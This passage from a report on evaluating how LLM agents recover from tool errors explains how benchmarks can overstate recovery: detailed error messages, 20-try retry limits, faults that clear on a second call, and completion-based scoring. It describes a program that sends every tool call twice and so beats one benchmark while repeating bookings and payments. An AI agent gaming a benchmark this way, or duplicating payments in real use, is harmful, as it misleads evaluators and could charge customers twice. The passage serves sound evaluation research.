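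A stricter experiment would change one thing at a time. After training, the researchers could test the model on the same errors with new tools, on the same tools with reworded errors, and on types of failure absent from training. A fourth test could move the error message, since Woo and colleagues found that its position alone can change a model's next action. In every test, the starting and trained models should continue from the same failed call.

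### How a benchmark can flatter recovery

A model may also recover well on a benchmark because the benchmark makes recovery easy, for example through detailed error messages. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model repaired 36 of 50 tasks, up from 14, when the feedback named the permitted alternatives. They also cite an audit of tool servers in which structured fields flagged 18 of 21 failures but never included the cause or a remedy. A model that learns from messages containing the correct value may do worse with a real service that reports only that something failed.

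Generous retry limits have a similar effect. An agent with an independent 20% chance of repairing a call on each try would succeed within three tries 49% of the time and within 20 tries 99% of the time. Its recovery would look almost perfect with 20 tries, though it is no better at choosing a repair. BFCL's limit of 20 retries per error can therefore hide large differences between models that would matter under a tighter turn limit.

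When a fault always clears on a second call, an agent can recover without detecting it. Dip and colleagues tested a program that sent every call twice and kept the second response. On ToolMaze's silent faults that affected only the first call, agents with this program completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. On Dip and colleagues' own benchmark, where faults repeated, 74.4% of answers were wrong with the program, about the same as with no protection.

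The program that calls every tool twice also shows why resettable environments can mislead. It repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard. In a simulator, the next run starts from a clean state, and a score based on the final answer may not count the duplicates, but in real use a repeated payment could charge a customer twice.

Scoring rules can also favor recovery by the model over recovery by the scaffold. ToolMaze passes a run with a transient fault only if the model itself calls the failed tool at least twice. If the scaffold retries the call and returns a good result, the run fails even though the user gets the same outcome. This rule helps measure what a model has learned, but not whether an agent with a retry handler would serve users just as well.

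A score based on completion can also overstate recovery. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test with faults from production incidents, corrupted values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them. About two thirds of those runs still passed.
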